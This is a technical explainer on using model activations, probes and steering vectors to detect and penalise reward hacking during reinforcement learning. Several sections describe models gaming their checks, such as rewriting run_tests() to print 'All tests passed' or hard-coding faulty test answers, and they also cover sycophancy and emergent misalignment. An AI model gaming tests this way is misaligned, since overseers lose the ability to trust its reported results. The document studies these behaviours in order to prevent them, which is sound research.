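# Using a model's internal representations to direct its reinforcement learning updates

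## Background: how a rollout changes a model, and what activations add

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or a second model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually depends only on the finished answer, such as whether its code passed the tests or whether a grader liked it. As it writes, the model also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Since late 2025, researchers have begun to use these activations as a second source of information about each answer. They look for a pattern in the activations that accompanies some behaviour, such as cheating on the tests or flattering the user, and use the pattern's strength to change how that answer affects the model's training.

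### One training step

The model in training is the policy, and one complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. Much of this work uses an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of rollouts. A reward function gives each rollout i a number r_i, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

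A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts have rewards 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Real groups are larger; *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 rollouts per question. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

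Some safeguards aside, the optimiser then updates the weights to maximise the sum, over all rollouts and all their tokens, of A_i × log π(token), where π(token) is the probability that the policy assigns to that token given the ones before it. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. In the standard version, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a clumsy line in a program that passed is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem. The safeguards limit how far one update can shift a token's probability and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

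### Two ways to earn 3.5

The rewards in the example are those Wu and Tang (2026) used in *From Rebound to Remedy* to train small models on LeetCode problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. Wu and Tang also let the models rewrite `run_tests()`, the function that checks the code, though no prompt suggested doing so. After 100 training steps, one rollout from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct earned 3.5 with a function that could return only 0 or −1 and a new `run_tests()` that just printed "All tests passed."

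This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing what the task's designers wanted. The advantage formula doesn't prevent it, because the only information it uses about rollout i is r_i. If one of the two rollouts above that earned 3.5 passed honestly and the other faked its pass, both get an advantage of +1, and the update makes both kinds of answer more likely. Likewise, an honest failure and a failed attempt to cheat both earn 0.5 and get −1.

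Giving every successful rollout the same push also reinforces the more common strategy more. Suppose that 2 rollouts in 100 solve a hard problem and 10 in 100 fake the tests. The fakes get five times as many pushes, and their share is likely to be even larger after the update. Dividing by the standard deviation can strengthen this effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions nearly every rollout gets wrong have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. In a group of sixteen where one rollout earns 3.5 and fifteen earn 0.5, the one success has an advantage of about +3.9. If that success is a fake, the update reinforces it almost four times as strongly as it would in an evenly split group.

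Wu and Tang's observations fit this arithmetic. Their models tried to rewrite the tests from the start but failed, because they wrote real test cases that their own code could not pass. From about step 10 the models went back to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems, and from about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with bare print statements. They returned to it sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could count in each update. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini-instruct was hacking 99.9 percent of the time on test problems where it had write access. Without write access it solved 1.2 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for the same model trained with the loophole closed. Wu and Tang acknowledge that locking the test file would be the simpler remedy here. They left it unlocked because a rewritten test is easy to identify, so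 any detection method can be checked against the truth.

### Activations, directions and projections

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers share information through the residual stream, which holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. From here on, "activation" means this vector at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

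Elhage and colleagues add that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single number in the list to mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for a direction, which is a vector d in the same space along which activations differ when a behaviour is present. The projection of an activation h onto d is the dot product h·d, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

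With two dimensions one can do this by hand. Let the direction for "cheats on the tests" be d = (0.6, 0.8), and give the four rollouts these invented activations:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 3.5 | +1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Faked pass | 3.5 | +1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1 | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
| Failed fake | 0.5 | −1 | (0, 3) | 2.4 |

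For the faked pass, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. The projection adds information the update lacked, because it separates the rollouts by method while the reward separates them only by outcome. But a projection also discards much of the information in an activation. An activation of (5, 0) would also score 3.0, though it is far from (1, 3) and its cause may have nothing to do with cheating.

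A probe can be used for a similar purpose. It is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled activations. It multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 activations for a 500-token answer, so with either method someone must choose which ones to read, and the rollout's score depends on that choice.

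### The assumption underneath

All this assumes that the behaviour corresponds to a direction, an idea usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it as the claim that, for a given property, there is at least approximately a single direction such that the projection onto it rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. People who build probes and steering vectors often take this hypothesis for granted.

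In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the linear representation hypothesis is several different hypotheses. One version holds that adding a concept shifts activations by a roughly constant offset. Another holds only that a linear function can read the concept off, and a third treats the whole activation as a sum of feature directions. A steering vector belongs to the first version and a probe to the second. Both have the same number of entries, but they behave differently under a change of coordinates, and evidence for one need not support the other. Penalising a rollout only requires reading the behaviour, but altering the activations while the policy writes requires a direction that has the right effect on what comes next, which a probe's accuracy does not establish, even when it is excellent.

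The rule "one concept, one direction" has known exceptions. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, which need two dimensions. These representations may be less continuous than a circle suggests. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in equal steps around the weekday circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as expected if the days were seven separate states. Naming a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so the gaps between days did not represent times of day. If a model represented shortcut-taking in this way, an intermediate projection would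 not indicate an intermediate degree of shortcut-taking.

Whether it is organised like this has to be checked for each behaviour. For test-rewriting, the early evidence is good. Wu and Tang report that their "shortcut" direction separated hacking from non-hacking rollouts with a score of 97.0, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57. These results cover only one, rather blatant, kind of hack in one environment.

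### Where a direction can enter the step

Practitioners can intervene as early as sampling, by adding the direction to the policy's activations or subtracting it, which changes the rollouts available to learn from. After sampling, they can lower the reward of rollouts with a high projection onto the direction, or raise it if the direction represents something desirable. In the example, taking 3 points off the faked pass's reward would lower its advantage from +1 to about −0.6 and raise the honest pass's advantage to about +1.7. They can also leave suspicious rollouts out of the update, which they call screening.

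The last place to intervene is the gradient, the computed change to the weights. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the gradient to a subspace taken from clean training. They report that this delays shortcut-taking on mathematics problems. The subspace is made up of directions of weight change, so the method is related to the others but does not read activations.

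### What a judge might miss

The obvious alternative is to have a second language model, the judge, read every rollout and flag any cheating. Activations might improve on that in two ways, though the case for one is much stronger than for the other.

The firmer one is that probes need little compute. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which linear probes recognised harmful prompts better than language models did. Each probe had 5,377 parameters, one for each dimension of the activation plus a constant, while the paper's estimate for GPT-4o-mini, one of the language models, is around 8 billion. Comparing parameter counts overstates the saving, because a large model has to process the text before there are any activations to probe. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy has already done that processing while writing the rollout. If the training system keeps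 the activations, a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications for each one it reads; if not, the system needs another pass over the text. Low compute use is also a large part of the appeal of probes for monitoring deployed models, as in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Activations may also provide information that the text does not show. A model's written reasoning can omit what drove the answer, and an answer can look fine while exploiting the grader. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) make this argument in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking, and trained classifiers to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then applied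 the classifiers to versions fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of data. The reward-hacking signal grew with the share of hacking examples, though it levelled off in Qwen. It also appeared at different points in the written reasoning, early for Llama and late for Qwen, so a method that reads only the final token could do well on one model and badly on another.

This is weaker evidence of hidden information than it seems. The classifiers learned to identify which fine-tuning a model had received, not whether a given answer cheats. To measure accuracy on individual answers, Wilhelm and colleagues treated GPT-4o's judgments as correct. On the versions trained with some hacking data, the classifiers' agreement with those judgments ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 in F1 score (1 is perfect). But agreement with a text judge cannot show that activations reveal what a text judge misses. Wu and Tang's hacks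 don't settle the question either, because a text judge can see a rewritten `run_tests()` in the code.

### How the idea reached reinforcement learning

Most of these methods existed before researchers applied them to reinforcement learning. Work on word vectors in 2013 found that simple arithmetic on them captured relations of meaning, and linear probes date from 2016. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) brought this work together under that name and divided the field into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to alter behaviour. Such methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. In 2025, researchers used persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, to predict and limit how supervised fine-tuning changes a model's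 personality. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples that can be inspected before training, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates new examples at every step. In late 2025, researchers started scoring these examples as they were generated, first on coding problems whose tests the model could corrupt.

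## Finding a direction for the behaviour

Scoring a rollout's activations requires a direction to project them onto. To find one, researchers usually collect examples with and without the behaviour, record the model's activations on both, and compute a vector that separates the two sets. The calculation can be a single subtraction. Choosing the examples is harder, because the direction will reflect whatever differs between the two sets, even if that isn't the intended behaviour.

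### The steps, for reward hacking

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to Qwen3.5-27B working as a coding agent. They used problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are deliberately wrong, so a program can pass only by a trick such as hard-coding the faulty answers. This makes the behaviour easy to define, since any pass is a hack. The model hacked the tests in 42 of the 103 rollouts.

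Next they needed contrasting passages, some where the model hacks and some where it declines to, for example by accepting that a test fails. These rollouts run to as many as 120 turns and contain plenty of ordinary work even when they end in a hack, so a judge labelled individual passages of about a sentence. Its hacking labels matched human ones with an F1 score of 0.784, so some of the examples are probably mislabelled.

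Within each rollout, Meek and colleagues compared the hacking passages with the rest to get one direction, and did the same with the declining passages to get another. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Both kinds of passage tend to come shortly before the model acts, and the researchers suspect that the shared part relates to finishing a stretch of reasoning. If they had used the hacking direction alone, an honest refusal could have scored partly like a hack. To remove the shared part, they scaled both directions to length 1 and subtracted the declining one from the hacking one.

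They averaged the activations over the tokens of each passage and computed a direction at every fourth layer. Using rollouts set aside for this choice, they kept layer 35, which best separated passages where the model hacked from passages where it declined to. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

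The choice of layer may not matter much. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer 44 percent of the way through each of three models. When they later tried ten depths, the best layer's average AUROC was at most 0.004 higher than that of the layer they had chosen. The choice of tokens can matter more if the behaviour is brief. Meek and colleagues noticed that projections became volatile just before a hack, and they considered whether the maximum would predict hacking better than the mean. If ten tokens in a thousand have a projection of 20 and the others have a projection of 0, the maximum is 20 but the mean is only 0.2.

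### Difference of means and logistic weights

The simplest formula subtracts one average activation from the other:

d = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Here h+ denotes the activations with the behaviour and h− those without it. The method requires no training or tuning, and a modest number of examples can be enough. Meek and colleagues build their direction from differences between h+ and h−.

The direction can also be the learned weights w of a logistic probe, σ(w·h + b), where σ turns the sum into a probability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while the probe uses every activation and can find a direction that separates the groups better.

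The two can disagree. Suppose, for example, that the second coordinate of an activation measures how much a rollout talks about tests. The first coordinate equals the second plus 1 if the rollout hacks, and the second minus 1 if it is honest.

| | Little talk of tests | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (7, 6) |
| Honest | (−1, 0) | (2, 3) | (5, 6) |

The group means are (4, 3) and (2, 3), so d = (2, 0). The hacks' dot products with d are 2, 8 and 14, and the honest rollouts' are −2, 4 and 10, so the honest rollout that talks a lot about tests scores higher than two of the three hacks. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1), which give every hack a 1 and every honest rollout a −1. The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so the difference of means gives it zero weight. But it indicates how much of the first coordinate comes from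 talk about tests, and the logistic weights subtract that part.

The direction d looks better for changing the model's behaviour. Adding it to the honest activation (2, 3) gives (4, 3), a hack with the same amount of talk about tests. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (3, 2), which the probe also scores as a hack, but part of that change reduces the talk about tests.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d. Σ records how much the coordinates vary within each group and how they vary together. If the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts, this direction is just d. If they are correlated, the two directions usually differ. How much they differ in practice depends on the behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing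 Coherence* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between the two directions of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model for compassion. For honesty, they were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect of the disagreement. They computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix and increasing the number λ moves the result from the fully adjusted direction towards the plain difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best adjusted direction detected the concept in new examples with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, adding the best detector to the activations changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as adding the difference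 of means, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two directions had about the same effect.

A penalty only requires reading the behaviour, so these results favour the adjusted direction. However, the adjustment relies on correlations in the extraction data, which reinforcement learning can break. Suppose the policy in the example changes so that an honest rollout moves from (2, 3) to (2, 0). The weights (1, −1) now give it a score of 2, higher than any hack's, although its projection onto d hasn't changed. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only to test data from the same distribution as the training data. The difference of means can also pick up correlations in the extraction data. If the hacks there had contained more talk about tests than the honest rollouts, d would have included talk about tests as well.

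A probe trained without a penalty on large weights can also find a direction that has almost no effect on the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows this for ordinary least squares, a relative of logistic regression that predicts a number. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, such probes predicted the target accurately but found directions along which activations hardly vary, and moving the activations along those directions had no effect. Adding the penalty, and choosing its size by the effect of these interventions, fixed the problem.

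### Sparse autoencoder features

Both methods above require someone to name the behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates. It is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned list:

h ≈ b + f₁(h)·d₁ + f₂(h)·d₂ + … + fₘ(h)·dₘ

For any one activation, nearly all the strengths f are zero. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature or latent, and work out what it represents from the texts on which its strength is highest.

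Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model's activations and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10 percent of the text incoherent. Subtracting one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, from the badly trained models' activations also reduced their misalignment.

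This approach is useful when nobody knows in advance what has changed inside a model. Few people would have looked for a toxic persona in a model trained on car-repair advice, for example. But it requires training a large autoencoder, and Wang and colleagues still needed a misaligned model and a grader to sort the features. Their features can distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes from a single prompt, but a penalty during reinforcement learning would have to distinguish between answers from the same model.

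### Optimised vectors

The fourth method skips the labelled activations. It freezes the model's weights, adds an adjustable vector v at one layer, and uses gradient descent to find the v that makes some chosen text more likely. Meek and colleagues did this in the direction away from hacking. They took 108 sentences in which the model commits to a hack and paired each with six sentences in which it refuses and submits honest work. For a sentence with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the losses were:

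- honest sentence: L = −Σ log p(yₖ)
- hacking sentence: L = −Σ log(1 − p(yₖ))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a token with v in place. Lowering the losses makes the honest sentences more likely and the hacking sentences less likely. Swapping the two sets would produce a vector that promotes hacking. Once a sentence's loss fell below 5, it no longer contributed to the objective, so that the optimiser would not lower the loss on a few sentences so far that the model became incoherent.

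Without intervention, the model hacked in 27 percent of 60 runs on the impossible problems and solved 75 percent of the original, correct versions. With the optimised vector added at one of the tested strengths, it never hacked and solved 82 percent, though the gain in solving is within the uncertainty of 60 runs. Subtracting the difference-of-means direction also eliminated hacking at some strengths, and at one of these the model solved 77 percent, so optimising the vector added little benefit here.

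An optimised vector is the least natural of the four choices for scoring rollouts. Its loss depends on the effect of adding the vector, and does not require hacking rollouts to project differently from honest ones. Optimised vectors are also hard to interpret. Meek and colleagues listed the vocabulary tokens that each direction promotes. The tokens for the difference of means included "trick" and "disguise", while those for the optimised vectors were mostly digits, punctuation and unrelated words.

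### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, automated the difference-of-means method for character traits. Their pipeline needs only a trait's name and description, such as "sycophancy: insincere flattery".

A language model uses the description to write opposing pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence. The model also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as requests for an opinion on the user's work. The original recipe uses five pairs of prompts and 40 questions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes this recipe among the methods it compares. Half of the questions are used for the extraction data and half for testing, a precaution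 discussed in the next section.

The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge removes answers that didn't follow the instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026), which reuses the pipeline for seven traits, keeps an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini scores it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the intended trait and at least 50 for coherence. Without this filter, honest criticism from a model that ignored its instructions would end up in the sycophantic group and bring the two groups' means closer together.

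For each remaining answer, the pipeline averages the activations over all response tokens. It then averages over answers in each group and subtracts:

v = mean(answers with the trait) − mean(answers without it)

The method produces a vector at every layer, and the user picks one. It scales easily because no person has to write or label examples. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic", with 2,400 rollouts on each side for every trait. The vectors also seem to keep working after further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, before any assistant training, and found that they still changed the finished assistant's behaviour.

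The model wrote every sycophantic answer under an instruction to be sycophantic, so v may partly represent having received that instruction. A policy that learns to flatter because flattery is rewarded has no such instruction in its prompt.

### What projection difference predicts

Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to predict the effects of supervised fine-tuning before running it. For a training prompt x with answer y, they let the untrained model write its own answer y′ and computed the projection difference:

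P(x, y) = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the average activation over the answer. The subtraction matters because fine-tuning on an answer the model would have given anyway changes little. Suppose one training answer projects onto the sycophancy vector at 5.0 and the model's own answer at 4.8, while a second training answer projects at 3.0 and the model's own at 0.5. The first training answer is more flattering, but the second should push the model further towards sycophancy because the difference is 2.5 rather than 0.2.

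The projection difference, averaged over a dataset, predicted well how strongly a model would show evil, sycophancy or hallucination after training on that dataset. Some of the datasets had no obvious connection to these traits, such as maths problems with wrong solutions. Chen and colleagues also scored individual examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. Training on the highest-scoring examples produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and training on the lowest-scoring examples usually produced less.

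Even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait, the remaining examples still changed the trained model in the predicted direction. This is better evidence that activations add information to a judge's reading than the fine-tuning experiments of Wilhelm and colleagues provide. But it concerns groups of selected examples and doesn't establish that the score was right about each one.

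Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested projection difference independently in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad (misaligned opinions, insecure code, wrong medical advice or faulty maths). They then ranked every example by its predicted effect. Removing the top-ranked examples and training again substantially reduced the evil and sycophancy that training had caused, while training only on the top-ranked examples increased both. Projection difference often performed about as well as influence functions, an established method that uses gradients to estimate how each example changes the model. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

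Projecting only the training answer, without the model's own answer, took 57 seconds. Kowal and colleagues warn that this shortcut can flag examples close to what the model already writes, and training on those would change the model little. They also derive projection difference as an approximation of their gradient-based method, but the derivation replaces two large matrices with the identity, so the retraining results are the better reason to trust projection difference.

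In reinforcement learning, the comparison takes almost no extra work, because the other rollouts in a GRPO group are the policy's own answers to the same prompt. But these results concern fixed training sets. Scoring rollouts during training needs separate evidence, such as the sycophancy experiment described in a later section.

### Written contrasts or the model's own rollouts

The easiest extraction data to obtain are sentences written for the purpose. A researcher could pair "I'll change the test so that it passes" with "I'll fix the function so that the test passes", write a few hundred variations and run them through the model. This needs no labelled hacks, so it can be used before the policy has ever hacked. Meek and colleagues wanted real hacks, so they had to collect rollouts that took about three hours each on a high-end GPU.

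A model's activations while it reads text someone else wrote may differ from its activations while it is hacking. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) raises this concern about lie detectors trained on text from people or other models. It instead prompts the model to write a truthful and a deceptive answer, and uses a judge to verify them. This produced a usable pair for about 90 percent of prompts. These answers are closer to the model's own style, but like persona-vector data, they come from a model that was told to misbehave.

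Kocielnik and colleagues compared the sources directly, using risk-taking as the behaviour. They built directions in nine ways for four models and measured their effect on two gambling tasks and on questionnaires about risk and personality. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 times the spread of effects from random directions.

| Source of the contrast | Effect on behaviour: cases that counted | Median size |
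|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | 42.1 |
| Written instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 11 of 16 | 6.2 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 |

The descriptions did change the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases. That group included a vector made with the persona-vector recipe, so a persona vector can change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. The written instructions also worked less well than the table suggests. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32 percent of the behavioural effect remained.

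Directions from the model's own choices had strong effects but transferred poorly, keeping 7 percent of their effect when moved from one gambling task to the other. If reward hacking works the same way, a direction from real test-rewriting rollouts might fail on a policy that starts hard-coding answers. Meek and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Subtracting their coding direction at a strength of 24 reduced hacking on ordinary written tasks from 42 to 28 percent, although a strength of 6 had been enough to eliminate it in code. Both studies tested the effects of adding or subtracting the directions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the same directions would score rollouts.

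When the direction will be used as a penalty, the model's own rollouts still seem the better source if they include hacks, because they resemble what the direction will score. If no hacks are available yet, written or prompted contrasts are a reasonable start.

### The steering test

The standard check for a direction v, however it was obtained, is to add it to the activations while the model writes. At the chosen layer, each generated token's activation h becomes h + s·v, where s sets the strength. The researcher gradually raises s and has a judge measure how often the behaviour appears. For example, if sycophancy rises with s and falls when s is negative, the direction has a causal effect on sycophancy.

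A steering result means little unless the text stays coherent. A large enough push in any direction makes the model's output incoherent, and a judge may well mistake some of that output for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore capped incoherent answers at 10 percent, and Meek and colleagues checked that the model could still solve ordinary problems. Random directions are another useful control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know", the share of uncertain wrong answers that became abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so a small part of the effect might have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

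A direction can detect a behaviour even if removing it doesn't change that behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions associated with a model giving up its answer under pressure, and removed them from the activations of three models. Removing directions with detection scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was clearly better than chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Only the direction with the highest score had an effect, but three models are too few to establish how high a score needs to be.

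A direction can change a model's behaviour when added to its activations and still be a poor detector. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference of means from text unrelated to truth, which differed only in whether the last word was likely or unlikely. Adding this direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations moved the model 70 percent of the way from treating false translations as false to treating them as true. But as a truth detector, the direction did worse than chance on some sets of statements, especially those where the likelier wording is usually false, so using it to reward truthfulness in training could have rewarded falsehoods.

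Steering shows what happens when someone adds a direction to the model's activations, but a penalty on that direction works only if the policy produces it unprompted. Kocielnik and colleagues found multiple directions that each changed risk-taking, so a policy might hack without using the one a researcher has found. The rollout's projection onto that direction would then stay low, and the hack would go unpenalised. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to project held-out labelled rollouts onto the direction.

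## Keeping the direction's data separate from what it will judge

A rollout is held out if it played no part in computing the direction. Testing on held-out rollouts matters because a direction separates the examples it was computed from better than it separates new ones. Even when the activations are pure noise, a direction computed from 60 examples in each group can separate those examples perfectly and do no better than chance on new ones.

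### What noise alone produces

With one example in each group, the difference of means is the vector from one activation to the other, so it always ranks the two correctly. This effect weakens with more examples and strengthens with more dimensions.

Suppose that the activations contain no information about the behaviour. Each has D coordinates, which vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and each group has n examples. Averaging n activations reduces the variance of each coordinate to 1/n. The direction d = mean(h+) − mean(h−) is the difference between two such averages, so each of its coordinates has variance 2/n. Adding up all D coordinates gives

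expected squared length of d = 2D/n

Because d is the gap between the two group means, the means lie exactly the length of d apart when projected onto d (scaled to length 1). Individual examples scatter around their own group's mean with a standard deviation of about 1. The direction therefore separates its own examples by about

√(2D/n) standard deviations

New examples had no influence on d, so their expected separation is zero.

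Activations in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions. With 60 examples per group, the formula gives a separation of √(2 × 3,072 / 60), or about 10.1 standard deviations, which leaves no overlap between the groups. The separation comes from each example's contribution to its own group's mean. If hᵢ is a positive example, hᵢ·d includes the term hᵢ·hᵢ/n, which can't be negative because hᵢ·hᵢ is a sum of squares. This term raises every positive example by about 5 standard deviations, and its counterpart lowers every negative example by the same amount.

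Real activations are correlated, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. The formula still holds approximately if D is replaced by (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes (perpendicular axes along which the activations are uncorrelated). If one coordinate has a variance of 100 and the other 3,071 each have a variance of 1, the effective number of dimensions falls from 3,072 to 769. The table shows the AUROC that normally distributed noise alone would produce.

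| Examples per group | Own examples, 3,072 dimensions | Own examples, 50 effective dimensions | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A direction's score on the examples used to compute it is little evidence of how well it will work on new ones, even when the behaviour does affect the activations. Suppose that hacking shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations along one axis, and that there are 3,072 independent dimensions and 60 examples per group. The difference of means separates the examples used to compute it by 10.6 standard deviations, hardly more than the 10.1 expected if hacking had no effect. It separates new examples by only 0.85 standard deviations, because most of its length comes from noise.

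Researchers still report measures of this kind. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a separation index, d′, computed by projecting the training activations onto the direction derived from them. The index may help compare layers, since every layer has the same number of examples, but noise inflates it more at layers with more effective dimensions.

Checks of stability can also be circular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes a reference direction from 500 pairs and compares it with directions from smaller subsets of those pairs. The similarity generally rises with subset size, at a rate that depends on the dataset. But because the reference includes the subset's pairs, even pure noise would produce some similarity. For noise, the expected cosine similarity between a direction from m of N pairs and one from all N is about √(m/N), which is 0.71 for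 250 out of 500, the paper's default number of pairs. Comparing directions from separate halves of the data is a better check, because their similarity would be near zero if they were noise.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because a brain scan also produces thousands of measurements from a few subjects. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call it "double dipping" to select part of a dataset and then test that part on the same data. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and couldn't rule it out in another 20. They don't conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since some distortions were probably small and some papers' main claims didn't depend on them.

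Their most useful example for this purpose is an analysis that looks properly separated. They used all the scanning runs to choose brain locations that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified which of two tasks a person was doing with over 90 percent accuracy, and it did equally well on randomly generated numbers. When they chose the locations without the test runs, accuracy for the task fell to chance in both the random and the real data. Accuracy for the type of object the person was viewing fell to about 75 percent, which was still significant.

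Using all the rollouts to choose a layer, a token position or a sparse autoencoder feature, and only then splitting them, would repeat this mistake. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a linear boundary can always separate 100 points in 100 dimensions, even if all the points come from the same distribution. A logistic probe with 3,072 weights can separate 120 examples even more easily.

### What the inflated score does in training

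Suppose a researcher labels a batch of rollouts, computes a direction from them and penalises the same batch during reinforcement learning according to each rollout's score, its projection onto that direction. The direction partly reflects incidental features of those rollouts, such as their topics or variable names. In rollouts labelled as hacks, these features raise the score, so the penalty lowers the advantage and the weight update discourages the features along with the cheating. In rollouts labelled honest, incidental features lower the score, so the update favours them.

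Labelling errors are especially harmful when the direction scores the same rollouts it was built from. An honest rollout mislabelled as a hack will probably score like one, because it helped define the direction. The score then seems to confirm the label, and the update penalizes honest work.

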